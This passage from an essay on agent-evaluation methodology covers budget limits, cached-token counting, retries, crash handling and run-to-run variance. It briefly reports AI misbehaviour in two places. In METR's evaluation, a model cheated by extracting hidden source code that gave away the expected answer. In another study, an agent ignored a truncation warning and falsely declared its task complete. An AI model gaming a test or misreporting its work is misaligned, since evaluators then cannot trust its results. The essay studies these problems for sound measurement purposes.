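Calls also get larger during an attempt, because the scaffold normally resends the whole conversation with every call. If each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, K calls send 2,000 × K(K + 1)/2 tokens in total. That is 2.55 million tokens for 50 calls and 10.1 million for 100, so doubling the calls roughly quadruples the tokens.

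When *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, raised its message limit from 15 to 30 and then to 50, measured token use often grew faster than the limit. Published results on SWE-bench Pro use limits of 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own attempts that the 50-turn limit corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and the 250-turn limit to about 16 million, which is about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

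A limit on tool calls caps the number of actions an agent can take. Agents can do more within the limit by joining several shell commands into one call, so it works best where calls are about equally large, as with database queries or paid searches. The evaluator has to decide which calls count; *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, excludes the call that submits the answer. On its defensive tasks, where agents search security logs to investigate an attack, additional calls often came after the agent had missed the key piece of evidence, so raising the limit mostly led to more searching in the wrong place.

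### Counting tokens, including cached ones

A token limit caps the text that a model reads and writes, so it tracks the model's work better than a call limit and doesn't depend on how fast the servers are. It favours agents that read selectively and write briefly. But token counts aren't quite standard. Masters and colleagues list a systematic difference of about 10% between counts from OpenAI's tokeniser and Anthropic's, and some harnesses don't count the tokens that reasoning models spend on hidden thinking. A limit on output tokens is also much looser than the same limit on all tokens, because an agent usually reads far more than it writes.

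Cached tokens cause the largest errors. Since a scaffold resends the same conversation again and again, providers store the part they have already processed and charge less for reusing it. They report the stored part in two different ways:

- Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the example of a question about *Pride and Prejudice*, with the novel already stored. The usage record lists 188,086 tokens read from the cache and 21 "input tokens". The model read 188,107 tokens, so "input tokens" here means only the uncached part.
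- LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* shows the convention that OpenAI uses (LiteLLM is a program that connects to many providers). The record lists 2,006 "prompt tokens" and states that 1,920 of them were cached, so the larger number already includes the smaller.

Software that assumes the wrong convention for cached tokens gets the total wrong. Syvokon, in *agent: Fix bug with double-counting tokens in Gemini*, fixed this error in the code editor Zed, which added cached tokens to a count from Google that already included them. Masters and colleagues found a request for which one convention gave 260,421 input tokens and another gave 130,213. The difference is 130,208 cached tokens, which the smaller figure already includes, so the larger figure looks like the same mistake.

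These errors change when the harness stops an agent. If most of the input comes from the cache, a harness that counts it twice will stop an agent with a limit of 1 million tokens at about 500,000. A harness that reads only Anthropic's "input tokens" field would record 21 tokens for the question about the novel, so an agent might never reach its limit. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for input tokens, tokens read from a cache and tokens written to one. An evaluator who stores all three can work out the total under either convention, and can check a single request by hand before starting.

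### Counting money

A money limit caps the total price of the model's tokens and any paid tools. It shows buyers what an agent can do for a given sum, and it favours cheap models and agents that use caching well. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens on most of its models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the 50-call example above, only 100,000 of the 2.55 million input tokens are new. If the rest are charged at a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as 345,000 ordinary tokens, excluding any charge for storing the cache. Without caching, the input would cost about seven times as much but would count the same towards a token limit. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, calculated that the same job on the same model would cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because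 of caching.

Prices change, so a limit of $2 buys a different amount of work next year. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing a dated price list and calculating every attempt's cost from it. The calculation can still be wrong. Masters and colleagues found one case in which a cost estimator gave $0.091 for work that the provider billed at $0.054. Evaluators may also forget to include the cost of tools. *Beyond Success Rate* plots its defensive results against the cost of model tokens alone and against a total that includes paid web searches and internet-address lookups.

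### Counting time

A wall-clock limit covers the model's generation, the agent's commands and any waiting for the provider's servers. It favours small models and fast servers, which is reasonable if users need an answer within ten minutes. But the same agent can score lower when the provider is busy. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though Anthropic hadn't formally measured the effect.

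Evaluators also start and stop their timers at different points. Masters and colleagues found two scripts in OSWorld's own code that record different times for the same task. A built-in pause accounts for at least 30 seconds of the difference, and starting the virtual machine adds 5 to 15 seconds. A 40-second difference is about 7% of a ten-minute limit. The evaluation software Inspect times working and waiting separately, so evaluators can see how much of an attempt was delay.

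Processor time is the total time that processors spend working on the agent's programs. Four processors running at full speed use four processor-seconds every second, and time spent waiting isn't counted. The measure favours efficient code and suits tasks where the agent's programs do heavy computation, such as training prediction models, for which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka allowed 18,000 processor-seconds per run. It doesn't include computation by the agent's own model, which runs on the provider's computers. The harness also has to count the processor time of every program that the agent's programs start, or some of the work goes unrecorded.

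Model providers can impose limits that the evaluator didn't set. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Some providers cut off answers below the length they advertised, others returned empty or incomplete replies, and a few requests reached a default timeout of ten minutes. gpt-oss-120B needed more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test, but several providers didn't allow that many. Epoch AI's test didn't use agents, but an agent makes dozens of requests per attempt, so at least one is more likely to fail. Whether to repeat a failed request is a separate decision from where to set the limit.

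### Memory, and Anthropic's experiment

Unlike tokens and time, memory use doesn't add up over an attempt. A memory limit applies to peak use, so a program that exceeds the limit for a fraction of a second can end the attempt.

Anthropic learned this when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computers. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Software that runs containers takes two separate settings for such a resource:

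- The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount that the system reserves for the container.
- The *kill threshold* is the amount above which the system shuts the container down.

Anthropic had set both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit to the recommended amount. If a task's recommendation was 2 GB, the container got 2 GB and the system killed it if it needed even slightly more. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

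Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations (1x) to no upper limit.

| Setting | Attempts stopped by infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No upper limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

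Up to 3x, the additional resources mainly prevented crashes. They hardly raised the score because most of the attempts that had crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had turned into a success, that would explain less than half of the increase. The rest probably came from agents using methods that need a lot of memory.

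One Terminal-Bench task shows how this happens. It asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing many data-science packages. This works when memory is generous, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and succeed within the tight limit. The memory limit can therefore decide which model does better on the task, just as the token limit did with Quick and Thorough.

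Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. The score rose steadily with memory and was 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline than at the baseline. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. The effect went in the same direction for several of its own models on Terminal-Bench, but it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

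Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a higher kill threshold for each task. For example, a task could be guaranteed 2 GB of memory and killed if it exceeds 6 GB, which allows brief peaks but still limits use. The gap should be small enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the guaranteed allocation met this condition.

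The condition is weaker than it sounds. A small experiment can almost never distinguish two scores, so even a very wide gap would meet it. A p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that memory has no effect up to 3x. The scores in that range differed by just under 2 points, and some of that difference could be real. A stricter test would require enough attempts to rule out, for example, a difference of more than 1 point.

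Anthropic advises leaderboard readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings. This is a rule of thumb based mainly on one benchmark. A 4-point gap could still come from hardware if one evaluator enforced strict limits and another had none, since scores under those two settings differed by 6 points. If both evaluators used the same machines and settings, hardware limits are no reason to dismiss a 2-point gap, though it might still be due to chance.

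### Fixing the limits beforehand

Evaluators can avoid choosing a winner by setting the limits before any evaluation run. The usual way to find sensible values is a pilot on the development tasks with a generous limit, followed by a plot of success against budget. McFadyen and colleagues use the slope at the right-hand end to judge whether the curve has flattened:

$$g = \frac{S(B) - S(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

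The growth rate g is the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in budget, and anything below 1 is treated as weak growth. If an agent scores 59% at 1 million tokens and 60% at 2 million, g is 1/log₁₀(2), or about 3.3, so the score is still rising. A small pilot can't measure g precisely. With 36 development tasks and one attempt at each, one more success at the doubled budget adds 2.8 points to the score and about 9 to g, so the pilot needs several attempts per task.

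Irregular, a security company that works with UK AISI, proposes looking at *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts. With a limit of $1 per attempt, they cost $90 in total and 5 succeed, which is $18 per success. With a limit of $3, they cost $240 and 30 succeed, which is $8 per success. With a limit of $10, they cost $600 and 36 succeed, which is about $17 per success. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that cost per success also fell and then rose on difficult tasks in both its own results and Irregular's. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a good choice for a business deciding when to give up on an attempt, but it is too low for estimating what an agent can do. In this example, the $3 limit misses 6 of the 36 successes achieved with the $10 limit.

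The pilot should include more than one agent. Quick's curve is nearly flat after 300,000 tokens, so a pilot with Quick alone would make that limit look ample, even though Thorough needs far more.

The evaluator then writes down each limit and what happens when an attempt reaches it. For a coding benchmark, the rules might look like this:

| Limit | Value | What happens when an attempt reaches it |
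|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 million, including cached and reasoning tokens | The harness makes no more model calls and grades the files as they stand |
| One command | 3 minutes | The harness stops the command and returns an error, and the agent continues |
| Total time | 2 hours, excluding waits for the provider | Same as for tokens |
| Memory | 4 GB guaranteed, kill threshold 12 GB | The system kills the container, and the attempt fails |
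| Money | No limit | The harness records the cost |

How the harness handles a run that reaches a limit, shown in the last column, can change the score as much as the limit itself. For example, an agent may have fixed the bug but still be running tests when its tokens run out. It passes if the harness grades the files as they stand and fails if the harness requires a formal submission.

Few published results give this information. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report scores on the five benchmarks, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards. They found no stated token limit in 69% of the sources, no time limit in 77%, and no turn limit or cost limit in 93%. Some of these evaluations probably had no such limit, but readers can't tell which ones.

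Every agent should also receive the same information about its limits, because some manage a budget badly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a limit of 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap programs that could process large amounts of data. Many ran out, and some of those did substantially better when the evaluators let them continue. Another agent stopped too early, with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. It opened a file with millions of entries, saw only the first 49 because the display cut off at 50 KB, ignored the truncation warning and declared the task complete.

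The paper treats managing a token budget as a distinct ability, which seems right for agents that will work under budgets. But if one scaffold shows the number of remaining tokens before every call and another never mentions it, the evaluation partly measures the effect of that difference. The evaluator can give all agents the same notice at the start and the same warnings during the run. If the notice states the limit, the agent's behaviour may depend on that limit, so the evaluator needs to run separate attempts for each budget.

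### Whether fixed limits understate ability

A common objection to fixed limits is that they make capable agents look weak. UK AISI has published the most detailed evidence for this, mainly from hacking tasks. In March 2026 it reported that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In a separate simulation of attacks on whole computer networks, UK AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

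The token limit also affects how fast the field seems to be advancing. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best recent models, the estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit because newer models make better use of additional tokens. The 14-hour figure is probably rough, because UK AISI has also written that its tasks are so easy for recent models without the 2.5-million-token limit that it can't calculate these lengths.

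The effect is much smaller on some other benchmarks. The table shows the average gain McFadyen and colleagues found when they exceeded the highest commonly used limit.

| Benchmark | Highest usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
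| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains depend heavily on the starting token limit. AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro. This is compatible with the small gains in the table because most of the improvement occurs below the highest usual limits. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

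The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the harness gave the agent feedback on whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it didn't, so part of the gain depended on help that agents may not have in real use. The hacking evaluations also gave agents feedback when they succeeded, but this is more realistic because an intruder can usually see whether a break-in worked. A larger budget doesn't always help much, even on hacking tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that substantially more tokens brought one model only a negligible improvement on Cybench.

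So the objection is correct for some benchmarks, and an evaluator can't tell which without trying larger budgets. But removing the limits would make scores harder to compare, because each agent's score would depend on how long someone was willing to pay to run it. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for some comparisons even though it says the limit understates ability. Progress is still clear under a fixed limit. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about 18 months later, completed 9.8.

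It is better to choose several budgets in advance, decide which one will give the main result, and report the score at each. AISI now evaluates models at multiple budgets and is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. If the agents don't know their limits, the evaluator needs to run attempts only at the highest budget and can calculate the other scores from the same records. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 100 similar tasks would cost about $5,000 per agent.

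Reporting results at several token limits also helps readers whose own limits differ. Given all four rows of the invented example, a buyer limited to 300,000 tokens per task would choose Quick, and one limited to 1 million would choose Thorough.

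## Retries, crashes and attempts left out of the score

Some attempts end by accident, rather than at a set limit, because the container doesn't start, the model provider refuses a request, or the harness crashes halfway through. An *infrastructure failure* is an attempt stopped by the systems that run the evaluation rather than by the agent's own error. The evaluator can restart such an attempt, count it as failed or leave it out, and the choice can change the score by more than the gap between competing agents.

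### What "retry" can mean

Evaluators use the word "retry" for three different events:

- *Resending a request.* The scaffold asks the provider's server for the model's next step, receives an error and sends the same request again.
- *Recovery by the agent.* One of the agent's commands fails, and the agent reads the error and tries something else within the same attempt and budget.
- *Restarting an attempt.* The evaluator abandons the attempt, restores the initial state and lets the agent begin again.

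Resending a request that failed with an error is fair, because the model hasn't produced an answer to replace. If the harness stops retrying too early, the score understates the model's ability. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried each question up to three times and scored any remaining errors as wrong answers. Providers that kept rejecting requests because of rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may send) got substantially lower scores. Epoch AI normally resolves all such errors before publishing its own results. Resending is harmless only after a genuine error, because a harness that also resends when a reply has the wrong format gives the model a second chance to answer.

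Recovering from tool failures is part of an agent's ability, because real tools fail too and users want agents that can cope. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) made tool calls fail on purpose while agents filed issues and reports in GitLab, a platform for software projects. In one experiment, a rate limit lasting one or five seconds blocked the agent's changes. GPT-4o mini fully completed 21 of 48 attempts when the software waited out the limit but left the next move to the model. It completed 46 of 48 when the software also retried the failed call once automatically. This automatic retry is part of the scaffold, so it counts as part of the agent, and a comparison between two models is unfair if only one of them has it.

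Evaluators can easily mistake an agent's poor recovery for an infrastructure failure. In another experiment, Gupta sent GPT-4o mini advice that included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. The agent failed 20 attempts whose counterparts with a neutral message had succeeded. In all 20, it hit a rate limit of one or five seconds and made no further tool calls, although it still had its tools. A hasty evaluator might read the final message, in which the agent blames the rate limit, and restart the attempt, even though the limit was temporary and the agent had given up.

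### Restarting only the failures

A restart gives the agent a fresh chance at the whole task. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p, and the evaluator restarts every failed attempt once and keeps the second result. The probability of a recorded success is then

$$p + (1-p)\,p = 1-(1-p)^2$$

If evaluators retry each failed attempt once and count a success on either try, the score is pass@2, even if they publish it as pass@1. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts gets 75%, and one that succeeds on 20% gets 36%.

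Many evaluators restart some failed attempts, though few would restart all of them. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work with the files on a personal computer, counts wrong answers as failures but reruns attempts that end in an empty or unparseable answer, a tool failure that blocks access to the files, or a hard timeout. The paper is right to state its rule, but an agent can also cause an empty answer or a timeout itself. If a fraction q of attempts end that way, restarting each of them once raises the success rate from p to p + qp. An agent that succeeds on 50% of attempts and times out on 30% would then score 65%, while one that succeeds on 50% and always finishes with an answer would stay at 50%.

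In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 under the default time limits, and for about 68% with some scaffolds. A rule that restarted every timed-out attempt would therefore give agents a second chance at most of their failures.

### When restarting a crashed attempt is harmless

Restarting a crashed attempt is harmless if the crash was unrelated to the attempt's chance of success. For example, if a power cut stops 10% of attempts at random, those attempts would on average have succeeded as often as the rest, so replacing them with new ones doesn't bias the score.

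Crashes that are entirely the machinery's fault can still be related to the outcome. Imagine 100 attempts at a task that an agent solves half the time. The 50 successful attempts take ten minutes each, while the 50 unsuccessful ones wander around for two hours. The provider's connection sometimes drops, and because long attempts are more exposed, it stops 20 of the unsuccessful attempts and none of the successful ones. The evaluator restarts each crashed attempt until it finishes. With s successes and f failures among the attempts that finish the first time, the expected success rate becomes

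$$\frac{s}{s+f} = \frac{50}{50+30} = 62.5\%$$

The score is 12.5 points too high, even though the agent didn't cause the crashes and the evaluator never looked at a grade. This example is extreme, but in Anthropic's memory experiment, most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would also have failed anyway.

UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a page of the Inspect documentation, warns about a similar problem. If a bug in an agent appears only with certain kinds of task, automatic restarts give the agent more chances at those tasks than at others. UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards that the results of restarted attempts don't differ significantly from the rest. A difference doesn't prove bias, because harder tasks take longer and so crash more often. Comparing restarted and uninterrupted attempts at the *same* task is more informative, but it requires several attempts per task.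 Even this comparison can miss the bias in the example above, where each restart is an ordinary fresh attempt. The evaluator also needs to check whether crashes become more common as attempts get longer.

### One run, three scores

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks. It passes 60 and fails 30, and 10 attempts crash. The evaluator can report three quite different scores:

| What the evaluator does with the 10 crashes | Calculation | Score |
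|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
| Drops them | 60/90 | 66.7% |
| Restarts them, and a fifth pass | (60 + 2)/100 | 62% |

The crashed tasks were probably harder than the others. The agent passed two-thirds of the other tasks, but only two of these ten when they were restarted. If it had a two-thirds chance on each of the ten, it would pass two or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. Dropping the crashes assumes that it would have passed two-thirds of them, so 62% is the most believable of the three scores, provided that the machinery caused the crashes.

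How the evaluator handles crashes can also decide which of two agents scores higher. Suppose a second agent passes 64 tasks and fails 36, with no crashes. It beats the first agent by 4 points if crashes count as failures and by 2 points if the evaluator restarts the crashed runs. It loses by 2.7 points if the evaluator drops those runs, because dropping crashes helps whichever agent crashes more often.

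If restarts are impossible, the evaluator can give the lowest and highest possible scores. Here the range is 60% to 70%, depending on whether the agent would have failed or passed all ten. Gupta did this when comparing the two kinds of message. Out of 1,944 planned attempts, 65 had unknown outcomes, 61 of them because of infrastructure interruptions. For GPT-4.1, both results were available in 188 of 216 planned pairs, and in those pairs advice raised the success rate by 1.06 points. With the missing outcomes included, the difference could be anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11 points, so the data don't show whether the advice helped or hurt. This range accounts only for missing data, and chance adds further uncertainty.

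### What evaluation software does with failures

Readers rarely get the counts they would need to work out such a range. Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 popular repositories for evaluating or training agents and other models, each fixed at a version from April 2026. None of them showed how many attempts had failed to run, hit an error or been skipped beside the headline score. The audit sorted them into three groups:

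- 31 drop failures without a visible count. AgentBench, for example, calculates accuracy only over attempts that ended without an error.
- 11 absorb failures into the score. In the library Verifiers, an error in the scoring code becomes a reward of zero, exactly like a bad solution.
- 9 record failures somewhere but don't show them beside the score. Inspect is in this group, although by default it stops the evaluation when an error occurs.

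The numbers add up to 51 because one repository handles failures differently in two of its parts. In the example with 100 tasks, software that excludes crashes would report 66.7%, and software that scores them as zero would report 60%.

Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by hand to cover different kinds of software, so the breakdown isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also examined what the code does, and a team may report more in its publications than its software displays. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a paper on how tool-using agents fail, reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned attempts in its additional experiments received a score. Its paired comparisons count any unscored attempt as unsuccessful. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, scored all 555 tasks in each of 16 runs and excluded none for infrastructure failures. Two attempts ended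 in errors because the model called a tool that didn't exist, and the paper counts both as the model's failures.

The largest change in the same paper's re-grading experiments, the 20.9-point gap between the two definitions of a pass on MLE-Bench, had nothing to do with crashes. The paper tested the effect of missing results by comparing two scaffolds for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were excluded. This modest 2.3-point change comes entirely from the choice of denominator. A missing patch should count as a failure unless the logs show that the evaluation infrastructure stopped the agent, because the agent was asked for a fix and didn't provide one.

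### Attempts that broke the rules

Evaluators face a similar choice when an agent finishes but cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended enormously on how METR treated these attempts:

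| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for scoring because the agent didn't solve the task as required. But this may understate the model's ability, since it might have managed some of the tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts also affects the result. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval became so wide. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

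### Tasks left out from the start

An evaluator can also remove tasks before any agent attempts them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, based on 477 of the 500 tasks because the other 23 could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI lists the 23 tasks and states that the score would be 52.1% if they counted as failures. If the model had solved all of them, it would have scored about 56.7%.

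Leaving out tasks is fairly harmless when the evaluator removes the same ones for every agent, without looking at how the agents did. The score then describes a slightly smaller benchmark. Scores are difficult to compare when companies remove different tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, GPT-5's score used 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's used 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI itself uses 484, and calculated that leaving out the other 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points. The most a model could gain is 3.2 points, if it solved every other task and none of the 16. Epoch AI thinks the real effect is far smaller, since agents in earlier runs had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

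Omitting a few tasks matters more as scores approach 100%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a top score of 97.0% on 1 September 2026. That leaves 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, fewer than the 23 that OpenAI omitted. The top three models were within 0.8 points, or four tasks, of each other. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores are so high.

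The evaluator can decide which tasks to remove by running the reference solution instead of an agent. Buchanan and colleagues use this check in their audit of Terminal-Bench. If a known correct solution fails, the task or the infrastructure is faulty, regardless of how any agent performs.

### A workable rule for failures

The evaluator should write down how to classify failures before the evaluation run. The table shows one way to do it.

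| What the logs show | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The container never started | Machinery | Restart the attempt |
| The provider kept returning errors after the allowed number of resends | Machinery | Restart the attempt |
| The grader crashed | Machinery | Grade the stored output again, without a new attempt |
| The agent reached its token or time limit | Agent | Grade the work as it stands |
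| The agent called a tool that doesn't exist and crashed | Agent | Keep the failure |
| The agent disabled its own network connection | Agent | Keep the failure |

The last row follows *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on administering computer infrastructure. It retries any failure during environment startup, before the agent can act. After that it scores every attempt, so an agent can't get a restart by breaking its own environment. If the damage prevents the grader from running, the attempt gets zero. This rule is simple and hard to abuse, but it penalises an agent when a provider fails halfway through. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of agents, allows restarts for infrastructure faults at any point and counts agent mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets as failures. This is fairer to the agent if the logs are good enough to identify the cause.

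Whoever decides which attempts to restart should not see the grades. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance on each of 100 tasks and passes 60. A harmless network warning appears in 20 logs, 12 from passed attempts and 8 from failed ones. An evaluator who reads only the failed logs blames the network and restarts those 8 attempts. About 5 of them pass, and the score rises to about 65%. An evaluator who makes the same mistake without seeing the grades restarts all 20. This discards 12 passes and produces about 12 new ones, so the expected score stays at 60%.

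The number of restarts allowed per attempt, for example two, also has to be fixed in advance and be the same for every agent. Otherwise an evaluator can keep restarting a favoured agent until it passes. UK AISI notes that some attempts hang every time the harness restarts them, so a fixed number also prevents endless loops. If an attempt still hasn't finished after the last restart, the evaluator can count it as a failure in the main score and also report what the score would be if it had passed. *ThunderSync* is stricter and treats the whole evaluation as incomplete if a task remains unavailable.

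When errors are widespread, it is better to fix the evaluation setup and repeat the entire run than to patch the results. Inspect lets evaluators set a threshold, such as 10% of attempts, above which errors make the whole evaluation fail. Choosing the threshold beforehand removes the temptation to repeat only the runs with disappointing scores.

Evaluators have to keep a record of the original failures. Mistral's *Retry failed records* describes a tool that reruns only the failed records and patches the results into the original run. This saves money, but nobody can later count the restarts unless the evaluator keeps a copy of the first results. When Inspect retries an evaluation, it writes a new log and keeps the old one.

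The evaluator then publishes the counts, either in a sentence or in a fuller record such as the "rollout card" that Masters and colleagues propose. For the example with 100 tasks, one sentence gives a reader enough to calculate all three scores: "Of 100 planned attempts, 60 passed, 30 failed and 10 crashed; we restarted the 10 once, and 2 passed."

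## How much identical runs differ, and how many are needed

Even with a perfect reset, fixed limits and a consistent rule for crashes, two runs of the same agent usually get different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst runs of a single setup were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Researchers often claim improvements of 2 or 3 points, so an evaluator needs to know how large this spread is and how many runs it takes to distinguish a real improvement from chance variation.

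### Where the remaining variation comes from

The most obvious source of differences between identical runs is sampling. At any temperature above 0, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but rounding errors remain. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

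A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on how many there are. An evaluator's results therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is with other people's work. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the common explanation, that parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong, since a graphics card that repeats the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same answer every time.

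These errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where a model's most likely next word was "know" in one attempt, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another attempt at the same question, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the two answers differed from that word on.

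Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, but 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. With a more precise number format, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

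Some serving software now has a mode that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, but it is slow. *BlockLock* (2026) measured more than twice the normal response time in vLLM, a popular serving program, and proposes a faster method that adds 5% to 7%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact repeatability cut the output of the whole batch by 56%. *Vosti* (2026) still found mismatches when using these modes in vLLM and SGLang, so they aren't fully reliable either. Evaluators who use a hosted model can rarely choose such a mode. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either don't let customers fix the random seed or don't keep results the same when their infrastructure changes.

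Exact repeatability is useful for debugging but doesn't help much with measurement. If an agent solves a task half the time, ten exact repeats of one attempt will all succeed or all fail, which hides the 50% success rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that fixing the seed works only for exactly the same model. Any small change to the agent produces a new random outcome, so a difference due to chance can look like a difference between versions.

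Other variation comes from outside the model:

- **Timing.** A test that takes 58 seconds on a quiet machine can exceed a 60-second limit on a busy one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, submitted programs to the practice site LeetCode, where 7.3% exceeded the time limit. They warn that the site can give identical code different verdicts.
- **Model graders.** *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use images and tools, repeated its evaluation three times from a fresh environment. The standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the model grader scored the same stored attempts three times, the figures were 0.95 and 0.79, so the grader alone may cause much of the spread. Three runs give only a rough idea, though. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.
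- **Changes at the provider.** If an evaluator tests one agent on Monday and another on Friday, and the provider updates its servers on Wednesday, the update can look like a difference between the agents. Alternating their runs spreads the change over both.

### Twelve setups, ten runs each

Bjarnason and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of this spread for agents. They used three models with public weights:

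- Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model
- DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming (it has no connection with the DeepSWE benchmark)
- Devstral-2, a larger programming model, which they used through its developer's servers

Each model was run in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the recommended one and 0, which made twelve setups in total. Ten runs of each setup on 500 tasks produced 60,000 attempts, which averaged about 31 tool calls each.

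The *run-to-run standard deviation* measures how much scores vary between runs with identical settings. About two-thirds of scores normally fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The table shows two of the agents at both temperatures, with all figures in percent or percentage points.

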